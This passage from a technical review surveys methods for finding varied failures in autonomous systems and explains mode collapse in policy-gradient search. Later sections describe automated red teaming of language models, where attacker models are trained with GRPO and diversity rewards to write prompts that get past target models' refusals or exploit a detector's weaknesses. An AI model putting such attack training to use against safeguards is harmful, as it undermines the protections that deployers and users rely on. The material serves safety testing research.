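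*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's reading of the car's position. Random search found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion method did so in 3% of 300 runs. The cloud computing cost per collision was 2 cents for adaptive stress testing and 52 cents for the diffusion method.

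However, the diffusion method's few collisions were much more likely than those found by adaptive stress testing, which is designed to find likely failures. Their log-likelihood averaged −1,491, compared with −2,870. Part of this gap may come from the length of the runs, since every time step before the collision adds a term to the log-likelihood. Still, the gap is evidence against the defence that adaptive stress testing repeats a failure because that failure is the most likely one.

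Warner and colleagues also conclude that the diffusion method found more diverse failures. This is plausible given the earlier results, but nine collisions is a small sample, four of them were physically unavoidable, and the paper includes no measure of their diversity. Its analysis of failure groups covers only the collisions from adaptive stress testing.

### Cost, assumed likelihoods and rare modes

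These methods need many simulations. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that sampling approaches assume simulations take few resources and leave out the resources needed to generate test cases. On the truck, 1,000 training runs of the diffusion method took 13 hours. At that pace, the 100,000 runs that Delecki and colleagues used for their harder problems would take 54 days on the same set-up. A tester can use the method without the far larger reference sets used in research, but then can't check whether the samples cover the failures of a new system.

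A harder problem is that these methods depend on the disturbance model as much as adaptive stress testing does. According to Corso and colleagues, testers build this model from expert knowledge or from data, and both are weakest for the unusual disturbances that cause failures. Small errors in the model have large effects. If the true mean of x₀ in the two-corner example is 0.2 instead of 0, the right corner accounts for 79% of the failures instead of 50%. Lipkis and Agogino note that leaving out a slight correlation between time steps can make a real failure mode impossible to find.

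Warner and colleagues avoid measuring the sensor noise by assuming the worst noise that a safety specification would allow. A real sensor that meets the specification should then be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is sensible for a safety limit, but it weakens the argument for sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood, because the likelihoods are those for a hypothetical worst-case sensor. Simulation also adds errors, and *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* starts from the observation that failures found in a simulator often don't carry over to the real system.

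Even with a perfect model and a perfect sampler, a sample can miss rare modes. A mode that accounts for one failure in a thousand will be missing from 37% of samples of 1,000 failures. If that mode destroys an aircraft and the others only delay a landing, it may still account for most of the expected harm. Giving severe outcomes extra weight, as Dawson and Fan do, helps if the cost function reflects their severity.

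A tester can also estimate how likely each failure mode is without sampling the modes in proportion to their likelihood. Lipkis and Agogino describe an importance sampling scheme that starts from several known failures, samples equally often around each, and corrects for the imbalance by weighting each sample by p(x)/q(x). A rare mode then gets as many tests as a common one, but the risk estimate still reflects how rare it is. However, the scheme can only sample around failures that an earlier search has found.

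## The case for rewarding the search for finding something different

A search for the most likely failure returns one mode by design, and even a perfect sampler reaches rare modes only after repeating the common ones many times. Some researchers conclude that likelihood is the wrong criterion for finding varied failures, and that a search meant to find different failures should be rewarded for doing so.

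A search for novelty can still help estimate probabilities, because it can supply the known failures that Lipkis and Agogino's importance sampling scheme needs as starting points.

In the version of the two-corner example where the left corner begins at −3.1, adaptive stress testing always ranks (3, 3), whose log-likelihood is −10.84, above the best point on the left, (−3.1, 3), at −11.14. Suppose the tester adds a novelty reward of w times the distance from the failure already found. Another copy of (3, 3) gets no reward, while (−3.1, 3) is 6.1 away and gets 6.1w. The gap in log-likelihood is only 0.305, so a w just above 0.05 is enough to send the second search to the left corner. But w can be too large. At w = 10, the best second failure is (−10, 3), a disturbance ten standard deviations from the mean, which no real system will meet.

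### Adding novelty to adaptive stress testing

In the 2019 crosswalk study, where adaptive stress testing found 25 failures of one type, Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One deals with collisions that the car could not have avoided. It uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance between road users and the proper response when they get too close. A program labels each time step of the car's driving as proper or improper, and a collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. In all other runs, this share replaces the miss distance in the reward. (The printed formula subtracts the share, which would steer the search away from bad driving. The surrounding text explains the opposite, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

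They tested this change with one car and one pedestrian, drawing 1,000 runs from a trained agent. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the new reward, it drove improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping when the pedestrian walked out in front of it.

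The other change rewards difference. The program cuts each path into n segments, takes the average position in each, and compares two paths by

D = (1/n) × (sum of the distances between matching segments).

A run that ends in failure earns a bonus proportional to its average D from the best failures found so far. Corso and colleagues tried this in the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, using Monte Carlo tree search and the same number of iterations for both rewards:

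| Type of failure | Original reward | With the difference bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures are the ones engineers could do something about, and finding them took no extra simulation. Most of the list is still the unavoidable failure, because the bonus does not depend on who was at fault. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to later work. The evidence is also thin, with one set of failures per reward in one scenario. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) also reports more diverse failures from a changed reward and tree search, but it too used a crosswalk.

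### Keeping the best find in every cell

A tester who uses a distance bonus must choose its weight. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing each find only with similar ones. The tester first picks a few numbers that describe how the system behaved in a run, such as where a spacecraft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. The program divides the range of these numbers into a grid.

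MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used versions, randomly alters copies of scenarios already in the grid and runs them. Each copy goes to the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell is empty, the copy stays. Otherwise, the program keeps the better of the two scenarios. A mediocre find in an empty cell therefore survives even if hundreds of finds elsewhere are better. Novelty search, an older, related method, ignores quality and looks only for behaviour unlike what it has already found.

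In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) used both methods to test trained policies, with starting situations as the disturbances. A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a safe run came to failing, so they scored a scenario higher when the policy earned less reward in it. They ran each search ten times, with 5,000 tests and a 50-by-50 grid each time. The table compares the median results with those of random search.

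| Task | Failures, MAP-Elites | Failures, novelty search | Cells with a failure, MAP-Elites | Cells with a failure, novelty search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landing a spacecraft | up to +206% | up to +152% | +189% | +138% |
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Taxi on a grid map | up to +12% | −23% | no clear difference | no clear difference |

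MAP-Elites found more failures than random search on every task, so a search can reward variety without finding fewer failures. The evidence that its failures were more varied is weaker, since they filled clearly more cells only on the lander. Even there, the number of failing cells grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of failures, so much of the added variety may come from having more failures. On the walker, MAP-Elites found 30% to 56% more failures than random search, but they filled no more cells.

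The lander also shows how much measured diversity depends on how behaviour is described. When Mazouni and colleagues compared failed runs by their final states instead of their first touchdowns, the failures from the two quality-diversity methods were up to 30% less spread out than those from random search. They attribute this to the spacecraft touching down in many different places and then sliding into the same edge of the terrain. An engineer studying landings would consider these failures diverse, while one studying what the spacecraft hits would consider them repeats. On the taxi map, by contrast, failures from the quality-diversity methods filled about as many cells as those from random search but ended in much more widely spread states, although this gain was unstable.

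They then tried four pairs of behaviour descriptors on the walker. Novelty search found 90% more failures than random search with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites was more consistent, finding at least 11.5% more failures than random search with every pair. A tester without good behaviour descriptors is therefore better off with a method like MAP-Elites, which also rewards quality.

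### Likely to fail and unlike the others

Another way to avoid a fixed weight is to treat failure and difference as separate objectives. INDAGO, an earlier tool, trains a small neural network on the training log of the policy under test to predict which scenarios will make it fail. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines scenarios to maximize the predicted probability of failure. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended this tool into INDAGO-Nexus by adding a second objective, distance from the scenarios already selected. INDAGO-Nexus keeps the scenarios that no other scenario beats on both objectives, then selects either the one most likely to cause a failure or the best compromise between the two objectives.

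In a parking task, INDAGO-Nexus with the compromise rule found fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 against 14.5 over 50 runs) but more distinct ones (7 against 5). Failures counted as distinct if the vehicle's paths fell into different clusters. For a simulated self-driving car, INDAGO-Nexus found 5.5 distinct failures and INDAGO found 3. For a walking humanoid, each tool found only one distinct failure.

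The gain depends on the settings. When the program selected the scenario most likely to fail, it found only three or four distinct failures in parking, fewer than INDAGO found with no diversity objective. On the car, the same rule did slightly better than the compromise. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the compromise consistently gives better diversity, but their figures for the car don't support this.

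Both tools start from failures in the training log, so they may report failures that the log already contains. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the parking test and counted only new failures. INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 in 50 tests, while INDAGO's type of predictor with an ordinary genetic algorithm found 5.4. Xu and colleagues also built a better predictor, which learns to simulate how a whole run unfolds. It found 10.2 new failures with no diversity objective, and averaging ten copies of it raised this to 14.5. These figures count failures, not kinds of failure, so they don't contradict the gain in variety. But they suggest that a tester with limited time may find more new failures by improving the predictor than by adding a novelty objective.

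A more accurate predictor can also make repetition worse. On the simulated car, the ten-copy predictor with a genetic algorithm found 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. The rest covered an average of 1.1 clusters of behaviour. Less accurate predictors covered more clusters, perhaps because their errors pushed the search away from the failures it had started with. Xu and colleagues solved this problem without a novelty reward, though it looks like a strong case for one. They drew 3,000 fresh scenarios at random and tested the 50 that the predictor ranked highest, which gave 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

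### The coverage-aware method

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, from August 2026, combines a better failure predictor with an explicit search for untested territory. It is for systems that are expensive to test, such as a physical robot, but have a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator. After a few random tests of the real system, each round goes as follows:

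1. From a large pool of untested scenarios, select those with the highest score on an information term, which measures how much a test would add to the territory covered so far.
2. Predict how badly the real system would do in each of these, and drop the ones below the failure threshold.
3. Divide the rest into as many clusters as the round has tests, and test the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster.
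4. Retrain the predictor on all the results.

The prediction in step 2 starts with a neural network trained on the real system's results. The stand-in then corrects it. For a given scenario, the program takes n similar scenarios and k further ones from the same neighbourhood, and computes

prediction = (network's average over the n) − β × (stand-in's average over the n − stand-in's average over the k).

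Suppose the network predicts an average severity of 0.6 for the n scenarios, and the stand-in predicts 0.5 for the same scenarios but 0.3 for the k others. The n scenarios were apparently more severe than is typical of the neighbourhood, so with β = 0.5 the program subtracts half of the 0.2 difference, and the prediction drops to 0.5. The program chooses the β that minimises the prediction's variance, which multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ²k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between the network and the stand-in. The variance falls by at most 25% with a correlation of 0.5, and by at most about 2% with a correlation of 0.15. The correction can't help if the network is wrong on average throughout the neighbourhood.

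The information term in step 1 uses clusters of the scenarios tested so far. Let Z be the cluster that a candidate would join, with "new" as one possible value, and let R be whether testing it would extend the covered territory. The term is the mutual information between them,

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is large when knowing R would remove much of the doubt about Z.

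The stated aim is to favour scenarios that lie between clusters or far from all of them. The formulas favour distant scenarios only up to a point. If a scenario is so remote that it would certainly start a new cluster, Z is certain and the term is close to zero. With a single cluster, the term can't exceed 0.53 bits at two cluster widths from the centre or 0.09 bits at three. The search therefore spreads outwards from the edge of what it has tested rather than jumping to the farthest scenarios. This is probably an advantage because the farthest scenarios are often the least realistic, like (−10, 3) in the two-corner example.

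The most informative experiment removes one part of the method at a time. It uses KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, to find scenes where a perception system misses other vehicles, and it uses a synthetic copy of the recordings as the stand-in. Coverage here is the average distance between the failures found. This average can be high even if all the failures lie in two tight groups.

| Version | Coverage | Share of tests that failed | Share that failed severely |
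| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Information term only | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| No clustering in step 3 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| No information term | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Neither clustering nor information term | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| No stand-in, same number of samples | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Exploration alone spreads the tests widely but wastes most of them on scenarios where nothing goes wrong. In the full method, the information term raises coverage from 0.60 to 0.78 but lowers the share of failures from 0.30 to 0.24. Clustering raises coverage by a similar amount without lowering the share of failures, presumably because it only stops the program from testing near-copies in the same batch. The stand-in accounts for most of the additional failures that the full method finds compared with exploration alone. The differences in severe failures are too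 small to interpret, especially since the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

How much it matters to find a fifth fewer failures depends on whether the tester is short of trials or of time to inspect the results. A team with thousands of simulated collisions can't inspect them all, so it loses nothing by finding fewer. A team limited to 30 trials on a physical robot may care about every failure, though each repeated failure also wastes a larger share of its trials.

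The method was given 30 trials, ten of them random, on a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands. About 20% of its trials ended in severe failures, while BAMS, an earlier method that tended to stay near the failures it found first, had none. This comparison is based on only two repetitions. The predictor also learned two symmetric failure regions in the space of commands. But the reported failures occurred when the robot came close to the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it, so the two regions seem to have a single cause, like the pendulum's two directions of fall. The method finds modes in the region sense because it rewards distance in the space of commands. It could search for different causes only if the scenarios were described differently.

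### Novelty rewards in red teaming

Red teaming of language models developed similarly. By 2022, researchers were training one language model to write prompts that made another misbehave. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) notes that an attacker trained only for success tends to repeat a single high-reward prompt. It instead trains the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, which is closer to sampling than to novelty search.

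*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three approaches from 2024 that made variety part of the objective. Curiosity-driven red teaming added a novelty reward, Rainbow Teaming used quality-diversity search, and Beutel and colleagues used multi-step reinforcement learning to reward attacks unlike earlier attempts. Such rewards have the same weakness as the lander's grid, because an attacker can earn them by rewording a few strategies. *PIPETTE* (2026) therefore rewards coverage of strategies instead.

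Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested how a diversity term affects an attacker that must handle goals outside its training set. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with GRPO. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions that a judge model used to decide whether an attack had worked. Without a diversity term, training raised their best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% of attempts on the training goals. On new goals, where separate detection programs judged the attacks, the rate rose from 21% to 29%.

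Training made the successful attacks slightly more alike on average, as measured by embedding similarity. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also wrote more varied attacks. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between success and variety, though it comes from a handful of models with different training set-ups.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for writing attacks unlike those of the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B as the target and one pass through the training prompts, the attacker did slightly worse on the training goals but better on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12b-it as the target and three passes, the combination that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals.

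They could not explain the collapse. They gave success and diversity equal weight throughout and lacked the computing resources to try other weights. The diversity weight may have been too large, but the same weighting had worked with the other target. The design of the diversity term may also matter. It compares each new attack with a fixed set of old ones and not with the attacker's own recent output, so an attacker could in principle get the full bonus by repeating one unusual attack.

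Their set-up also produces variety without a diversity term, because each training prompt gives the attacker a particular example and disguise to use. The attacks tended to follow these suggestions, so they were diverse. In earlier experiments with a single goal and a detection program as the reward, the attacks were simpler and more often exploited weaknesses in the detector. The drawback of relying on suggestions is that the variety depends on the ideas the larger model thought of beforehand.

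## Why policy-gradient search settles on one failure mode

A policy-gradient search can end up on one failure mode because its objective has a single best answer, because its policy can represent only one peak, or because its updates favour whichever mode is already more common. Several of these causes can be at work in the same search, and each calls for a different remedy. Adding a diversity reward treats the collapse but doesn't explain it. When Delecki and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing with PPO on the spacecraft lander, it covered only 3% of the reference failures, and any of the three causes could have been responsible.

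### An objective with one best answer

Lee and colleagues define adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely path to a failure, and there is usually one such path. A better optimiser would only return that path more reliably, and restarting the search wouldn't help either, so a tester who wants to find other kinds of failure has to change the objective.

The same thing happens without a likelihood term if failures earn different rewards. A mixed policy's mean reward is an average over the disturbances it chooses, so it can't exceed the reward of the best one. If one failure mode earns 1 and another earns 0.99, the best policy never chooses the second, although the engineers might not care about the difference. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the optimal policy is deterministic, and that a softmax policy (defined below) can only approach it as its parameters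 go to infinity.

If every failure receives the same reward, a search that always finds one mode has the same mean reward as a search that splits its trials evenly between two. The objective therefore does not distinguish between these searches, and the mix of failures depends on the policy and its updates.

### A policy with one peak

When disturbances are continuous numbers, the policy is often a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation the search adjusts. Suppose x₁ in the two-corner example is always at least 3, so the search only chooses x₀. A normal distribution centred on the safe strip would need a standard deviation of about 240 for 99% of its draws to fail. If it is centred on x₀ = 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, almost every draw fails. A normal distribution can therefore produce a high failure rate from plausible disturbances only by concentrating on one side,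 even if both sides earn the same reward.

A policy with more peaks can cover both sides but isn't guaranteed to. The cross-entropy method, for example, had low coverage even with two peaks.

One peak per time step is also less restrictive than one peak per run. If the policy can see a pendulum's state, a small random push at the start may decide which way the pendulum leans, and later pushes can continue in that direction. The policy then produces falls on both sides, although each push comes from a distribution with one peak. A language model is more flexible still, because it chooses each word from a long list and can represent many kinds of text. Having too few peaks is therefore unlikely to explain why red-teaming attackers collapse.

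### How the update favours the more common mode

A small calculation isolates the effect of the updates. Suppose that in each trial a search chooses failure mode 1, failure mode 2 or no failure, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 respectively. The objective does not favor either mode, and the policy can represent any split between them, so neither of the other causes applies.

The policy is a softmax policy, which stores a number θ, called a logit, for each choice. The probability of choice i is

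pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₀)),

where θ₀ belongs to "no failure". Policy-gradient search changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the mean reward. For a softmax policy, this effect is the probability of the choice times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean, a form that *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) also uses. The mean reward here is m = p₁ + p₂, so with small steps the two failure logits grow at the rates

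dθ₁/dt = p₁(1 − m) and dθ₂/dt = p₂(1 − m).

Both modes pay the same, but the more common one gets the larger update because the search draws it more often. Dividing one rate by the other gives

dθ₁/dθ₂ = p₁/p₂ = exp(θ₁)/exp(θ₂),

which rearranges to exp(−θ₁)dθ₁ = exp(−θ₂)dθ₂. Integrating both sides shows that

exp(−θ₁) − exp(−θ₂)

stays constant throughout training.

Let the search start with probabilities of 0.02 for mode 1, 0.01 for mode 2 and 0.97 for no failure, and set each logit to the logarithm of its probability. Then exp(−θ₁) is 50, exp(−θ₂) is 100, and the difference is −50. As θ₁ grows, exp(−θ₁) shrinks towards zero, so exp(−θ₂) can fall only from 100 to 50. The logit of mode 2 can therefore rise by at most 0.69 in the whole of training, while that of mode 1 has no upper limit. The sum of the three logits also stays constant, which fixes the probabilities at every stage:

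| Failure rate | Probability of mode 1 | Probability of mode 2 | Ratio of mode 1 to mode 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% (start) | 0.020 | 0.010 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.071 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.846 | 0.054 | 16 |
| 99% | 0.971 | 0.019 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.993 | 0.006 | 157 |

Mode 2 rises to a peak of about 7.4% and then declines, although it still earns the same reward as mode 1. When the failure rate reaches 99%, a tester who draws 1,000 disturbances would still see about 19 failures of mode 2. If mode 2 had started at 0.001, the ratio of mode 1 to mode 2 at that failure rate would be about 1,290 to 1, and the tester would expect fewer than one.

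If the modes start out exactly equal, the exact gradient keeps them equal. But real searches estimate the gradient from a batch of trials, and sampling noise soon makes the modes unequal. When each mode has a probability of 0.01, a batch of 100 trials has a 37% chance of containing no failure of mode 2. The updates then amplify any early imbalance, so repeated searches may settle on different modes.

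In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same feedback for any number of outcomes and test it on a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both goals early in training but ended up choosing the goal with more paths almost every time, even with an added reward for randomness. A failure search faces the same problem when many more disturbances lead to one failure mode than to another.

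Their paper overstates the problem, though, when it calls the growth of the imbalance exponential and collapse inevitable under any algorithm. In the three-choice example, the updates shrink as the mean reward approaches 1, and in the long run doubling the ratio takes four times as many steps. GRPO divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards. With large batches, this leaves the constant unchanged but speeds up the late growth, so doubling the ratio takes only twice as many steps. Some algorithms don't increase the imbalance at all.

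### Updates and penalties that keep the ratio

The natural policy gradient is one such algorithm. It measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the update for a softmax policy, which multiplies each probability by exp(step size × value of the choice) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Both failure modes have a value of 1, so both get the same factor. At a failure rate of 99%, mode 1 has a probability of 0.66 and mode 2 has 0.33, so the ratio is still two to one.

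This prevents the updates from making an imbalance worse, but it doesn't correct one that existed at the start. The exact update also requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter, so large networks require approximations.

A more common precaution is a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which I'll call the base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The search then maximises

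mean reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one choice to another can't improve the objective, so R − β log(p/p_base) must have the same value for every choice, where R is its reward. Solving for p gives

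p ∝ p_base × exp(R/β).

With equal rewards, the exponential is the same for both modes, and the ratio stays at two to one for every β. If β is 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.0015. The picture changes when rewards differ even slightly. If mode 1 earns 1 and mode 2 earns 0.99, their ratio is 2 × exp(0.01/β):

| Penalty strength β | Ratio of mode 1 to mode 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.2 |
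| 0.01 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 44,000 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings define a target concentrated on one kind of output, so even an algorithm that reaches it perfectly will collapse. They propose raising the reward of good outputs that the base policy rarely produces. In the example with equal rewards, mode 2 would need a reward of 1 + β log 2, or about 1.07 when β is 0.1, to become as common as mode 1. GX-Chen and colleagues apply these corrections to individual outputs, so a failure mode with many different disturbances would still get more probability than one with few.

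All of this assumes that the policy can represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when it can't. When β is small, increasing the share of valid outputs matters more than keeping variety, and the policies with the highest share tend to repeat a few outputs. Lowering β then narrows the policy, and a penalty meant to preserve the base policy's variety no longer does so. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, so how much it contributes in practice is unclear.

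### Loss of variety in red teaming

Tava studied mode collapse in two experiments with language models in November 2026. The first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce a loss of variety that *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) had reported. Qwen2.5-14B wrote attacks against a smaller language model, Phi-4-mini. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a third model judged whether they worked. Each attack received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, with no reward for novelty. GRPO then updated the attacker. After every second attacker update, the defender learned to refuse some of the attacks that had succeeded.

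Tava measured variety by attack diversity retention. For each of 26 other requests, the attacker wrote eight attacks, and a separate model turned each attack into an embedding. Retention compares the average distance between attacks on the same request before and after training:

retention = (sum over requests of the average distance, trained attacker) / (the same sum, untrained attacker).

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. Since the measure compares attacks on the same request, an attacker can't score well just by receiving different requests. But it can't show how many kinds of attack remain, so it doesn't measure mode coverage.

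Three runs with different random seeds ended with retention of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. In two runs, retention rose well above 1 before falling, reaching 1.66 in one of them, so a tester who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training increased variety.

Part of the decline is due to length, because attacks became longer during training and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training began. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is a smaller loss but still a loss in every run. A separate sorting of successful attacks into seven families also showed diversity falling, with one family's share rising from 14% early in training to 63% at the end. This sorting used the same embeddings,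 so it isn't independent evidence.

The three runs agree closely, but they share one set of test requests, one embedding model and one judge, and nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand. Tava also decided to stop after seeing low retention in all three runs, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Where the narrowing begins

The follow-up study tested six possible explanations. The defender might block some attacks and leave the attacker with fewer that work. Some attacks might succeed more often for reasons unrelated to training. Rewarding successful attacks might make them more common, which would then produce more of the same. The other three explanations were the limit on how many attacks each update uses, the size of the updates, and the measure itself.

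Tava compared the original set-up with one variation that kept the defender fixed and another that halved the attacker's learning rate. Each ran once, for 24 iterations, from the same seed. The success rates below are for attacks on the untrained defender.

| | Both models trained | Defender frozen | Half learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
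| Retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attack success rate, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success rate, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Retention adjusted for length, iteration 24 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The defender can't be the main cause of the collapse, because the attacker lost variety even when the defender was frozen. It lost variety sooner in that run, which suggests that a changing defender delays the collapse by making the attacks the attacker uses most less reliable. But this comparison uses only one run of each set-up. The two set-ups were identical until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen-defender run also began with two extremely large updates. Still, its retention at iteration 12 was well below that of all four runs with a changing defender and the full learning rate, which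 ranged from 0.70 to 0.891.

There was no sign that halving the learning rate preserved variety at a given success rate. It seemed to preserve almost all of the variety at iteration 12, but the attacker had also learned much less by then. When between 50% and 60% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.71 with the lower learning rate, 0.87 in the original set-up and 0.64 with the frozen defender, though each average covers only one to four checkpoints. The three-choice calculation gives a similar result, because the split between the modes there depends on the failure rate the search has reached, not on its step size.

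The strongest evidence suggests that the reward causes the search to settle on one failure mode. In the three earlier runs, Tava compared the successful attacks with all valid attacks at each of the 72 updates, and the successful ones were less varied every time. The updates aren't independent tests because they come from only three runs, but the difference was present from the first update. Over iterations 2 to 12, an attack was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks on the same request if its nearest neighbour in the previous iteration had succeeded. This advantage was about the same in all three set-ups.

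Both findings suggest that rewarding success narrows the attacker's set of attacks, but they can't explain the whole decline. Over the first 12 iterations of the run with the frozen defender, the successful attacks had between 79% and 92% of the spread of all valid attacks. If training had only removed the unsuccessful attacks and kept the rest in proportion, as the KL-regularised optimum does when every success earns the same reward, retention should have stayed at roughly 0.8 or 0.9, but it fell to about 0.5. Feedback like that in the three-choice example, where common successes gain more than rare ones, could explain the additional loss.

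Tava didn't test this feedback directly, which would have required recording the probability of the same attacks before and after an update. An indirect check gave mixed results. In the three earlier runs, the families that were overrepresented among successful attacks showed little tendency to become more common in the next iteration (correlations of 0.147, 0.085 and −0.009). The correlations were higher in the three new runs, between 0.30 and 0.65. The families may be too broad for this check, since in one earlier run the attacks within each family became more alike while the mix of families became more even.

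The limit on attacks per update made little difference, because the selected attacks were as varied as the rest. The choice of measure mattered more. Adjusting for length raised retention at iteration 24 by 0.05 to 0.14, about half of the apparent loss in the run with the lower learning rate. A second measure, which compared the three-word sequences in each pair of attacks, did not decline in any run and stayed within 4% of its initial value.

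The word-level result is weaker evidence against collapse than it seems, because two attacks can follow the same plan while sharing hardly any three-word sequences. The measure started at 0.95, where 1 means that two attacks share no such sequences. Late in the run where both models trained, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words, but a shared four-word opening adds only two shared sequences. Still, Tava used only one embedding model, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

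### Rewarding a set instead of a single attempt

Tava suggests changing the reward but didn't test this. A simple change would be to divide each reward by how common its outcome currently is, which cancels the advantage of the more common mode. In the three-choice example, the search would then settle at an even split. Sinha, Elango and Liu added this correction to GRPO and tested it on three reasoning tasks with known sets of valid answers. Their method recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the valid answers, compared with 16%, 32% and 9.5% for ordinary GRPO. But it requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy with a list of answers but hard when nobody has listed the failure modes.

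Set-based reinforcement learning rewards several attempts together. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, draw a set of attempts from the policy, score the set, and give every attempt in it the same credit. Their score, which they call a polychromic objective, is

score = average reward of the set × diversity of the set,

where diversity is the share of attempts that are distinct, or zero if they are all alike. Because the score is a product, a set of identical successes earns nothing, and neither does a varied set without any success.

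In the three-choice example with sets of two, two failures of different modes score 1, one failure and one safe trial score 0.5, and two trials of the same kind score 0. The best policy now chooses each failure mode half of the time. At the start, mode 1 still gets larger updates because it is more common. But once it makes up more than half of the trials and few trials are safe, its logit falls and mode 2's rises. Hamid and colleagues prove more generally that when a successful action becomes common enough, the objective stops pushing the policy towards sets that contain only that action.

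A failure search would need to adapt the diversity term. With sets of four, the size used in their experiments, the best policy in the example spends about a tenth of its trials on safe disturbances, because a safe trial counts as a third kind of outcome and makes the set more diverse. Counting only distinct kinds of failure would remove this incentive, but it would also make the search less likely to explore around unusual safe trials, where it may later find a failure.

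Hamid and colleagues tested the objective with PPO on five sets of navigation tasks in small grid worlds. It had a higher success rate than ordinary PPO on all five (80% against 46% on the simplest), though REINFORCE with an exploration bonus did slightly better on two. With many attempts per task, it usually solved at least as many tasks as the original policy, while ordinary PPO and REINFORCE solved fewer. The method has to restart the task from chosen intermediate states, which is easy in most simulators but often impossible with a physical robot.

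*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. The method generates eight answers to each mathematics problem and uses a second model to group them by strategy. It then forms smaller sets from the eight and credits each answer with the average score of the sets that contain it, relative to the overall average. This requires no more answers than ordinary GRPO, apart from the added need for a second model.

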